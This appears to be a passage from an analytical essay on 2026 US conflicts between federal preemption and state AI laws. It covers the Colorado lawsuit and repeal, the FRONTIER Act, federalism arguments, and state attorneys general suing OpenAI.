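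The order didn't stop states from pursuing AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, with Republicans among the sponsors, and found no sign that the White House had withheld any money. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the legislature almost unanimously, and its sponsor dismissed the threat, calling the state "pretty independent."

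### Colorado gives way

Colorado had less success. Its 2024 law required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI used in areas such as mortgage lending, college admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on April 9, 2026, before it took effect. xAI had already sued California in December 2025 over a law on disclosing training data. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the Colorado case.

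The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department didn't argue that federal law preempted Colorado's. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement didn't mention the new task force.

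Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, who expected legislators to change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The judge did not rule that the law was unconstitutional. On May 14 the governor signed a much narrower replacement, focused on telling people when companies use automated systems to make decisions about them.

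*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from both industry and the federal government. Their effects are hard to separate. The governor had already supported the ten-year ban, and governors elsewhere had vetoed or derailed broad AI bills without any federal lawsuit. But the case shows that, even without a win in court, a federal lawsuit can strengthen a law's opponents inside the state and make them more willing to settle.

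The administration continued to oppose state AI laws. In July, a new federal proposal targeted state AI laws over ideology and singled out Colorado's, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*). That filing seems inconsistent with the White House's assurance that it wouldn't target state laws protecting consumers and children.

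### Congress tries again

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After criticism from both parties, they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, a revised bill with a narrower override.

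The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to a new Commerce Department official and submit to independent audits. The three states had already adopted much the same duties, including the audits, which Illinois had just added. States can evidently influence national policy even if they later lose the right to enforce their own version. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers, whom the California and Illinois laws protect.

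*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill, including a duty for developers to guard against catastrophic risks. The bill would override state AI laws and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, a power that goes well beyond what the three state laws require. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

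Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections. Members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Overturning a veto requires two-thirds of both houses. By early December, Congress still had not overridden the three frontier laws, and SB 53 had been in force for eleven months.

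### One market or fifty

The case for national rules is stronger than its opponents sometimes admit. In his order, Trump warns that 50 different sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* quotes him as saying that China will "easily catch us" without a single standard. State laws are already numerous, with 38 states adopting about 100 AI measures in 2025.

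Oates's theory also supports this side. A cyberattack or biological weapon made with a frontier model could harm people in every state, so the potential spillovers are large. Repeating expensive model tests for each state would also waste money. Texans and Floridians can't vote for the California legislators whose rules shape the models they use.

But these arguments apply less well to the three frontier laws than to state AI laws in general. The three laws closely resemble each other, and their main duties fall on companies too large to count as start-ups. The China argument would need evidence that publishing a framework or hiring an auditor noticeably slows a company down. Fifty conflicting audits might, but only one state requires an audit so far.

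Supporters of state AI laws argue that states have to protect residents while Congress does nothing. In the Washington Examiner's *Federalism doesn't end with artificial intelligence*, Justin Haskins of the conservative Heartland Institute adds that voters can more easily hold nearby officials to account, and that states can coordinate voluntarily, as they did when they adopted a common commercial code. He also claims that the Constitution gives Congress no power to impose a blanket ban on state AI rules, but this goes too far because Congress can regulate interstate commerce, as he accepts later in the article.

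Much of the disagreement is about what would replace the state laws. Oates's theorem compares local provision with central provision, but the ten-year ban would have replaced many state rules with no rule at all. The FRONTIER Act would at least create a national rule. Not all state officials object to national rules. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

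### What skill is worth without authority

AI could help states do all of this work better. A legislator's aide could compare a draft with every similar law in the country, an inspector could check a 200-page framework against a developer's incident reports, and an attorney general's office could search millions of documents before a trial. The Justice Department can use the same tools. A small task force could have a model read every state AI bill and pick the ones most likely to lose in court.

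A state law's expected effect depends on both how well the state enforces it and whether the law survives. Let *p* be the chance that it survives and *q* the quality of enforcement, as a share of perfect enforcement. The expected effect is then *p* × *q*. With invented figures of 0.8 for *p* and 0.5 for *q*, the expected effect is 0.4. If AI raises *q* to 0.9, the expected effect rises to 0.72. If the federal government's lawyers also use AI and cut *p* to 0.6, it falls to 0.54. If Congress validly overrides the law, *p* is zero, and so is the expected effect, however well the state could enforce the law.

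Competence still matters when *p* is above zero. A well-drafted law gives the Justice Department fewer grounds to challenge it, and a state gains little from demanding reports it can't understand. American states also have courts and an elected Congress that can check the president, and the Senate vote of July 2025 protected state AI laws more than any drafting software could have. Beijing, by contrast, could simply instruct its localities to use shared models.

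States can also use their expertise to enforce laws that aren't specific to AI. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. The suits relied on ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The attorneys general coordinated the suits but filed them separately, so the states share the legal work and each can still decide whether to settle. A federal act that overrode only AI-specific laws might not block such cases, although Congress could write a broader one.
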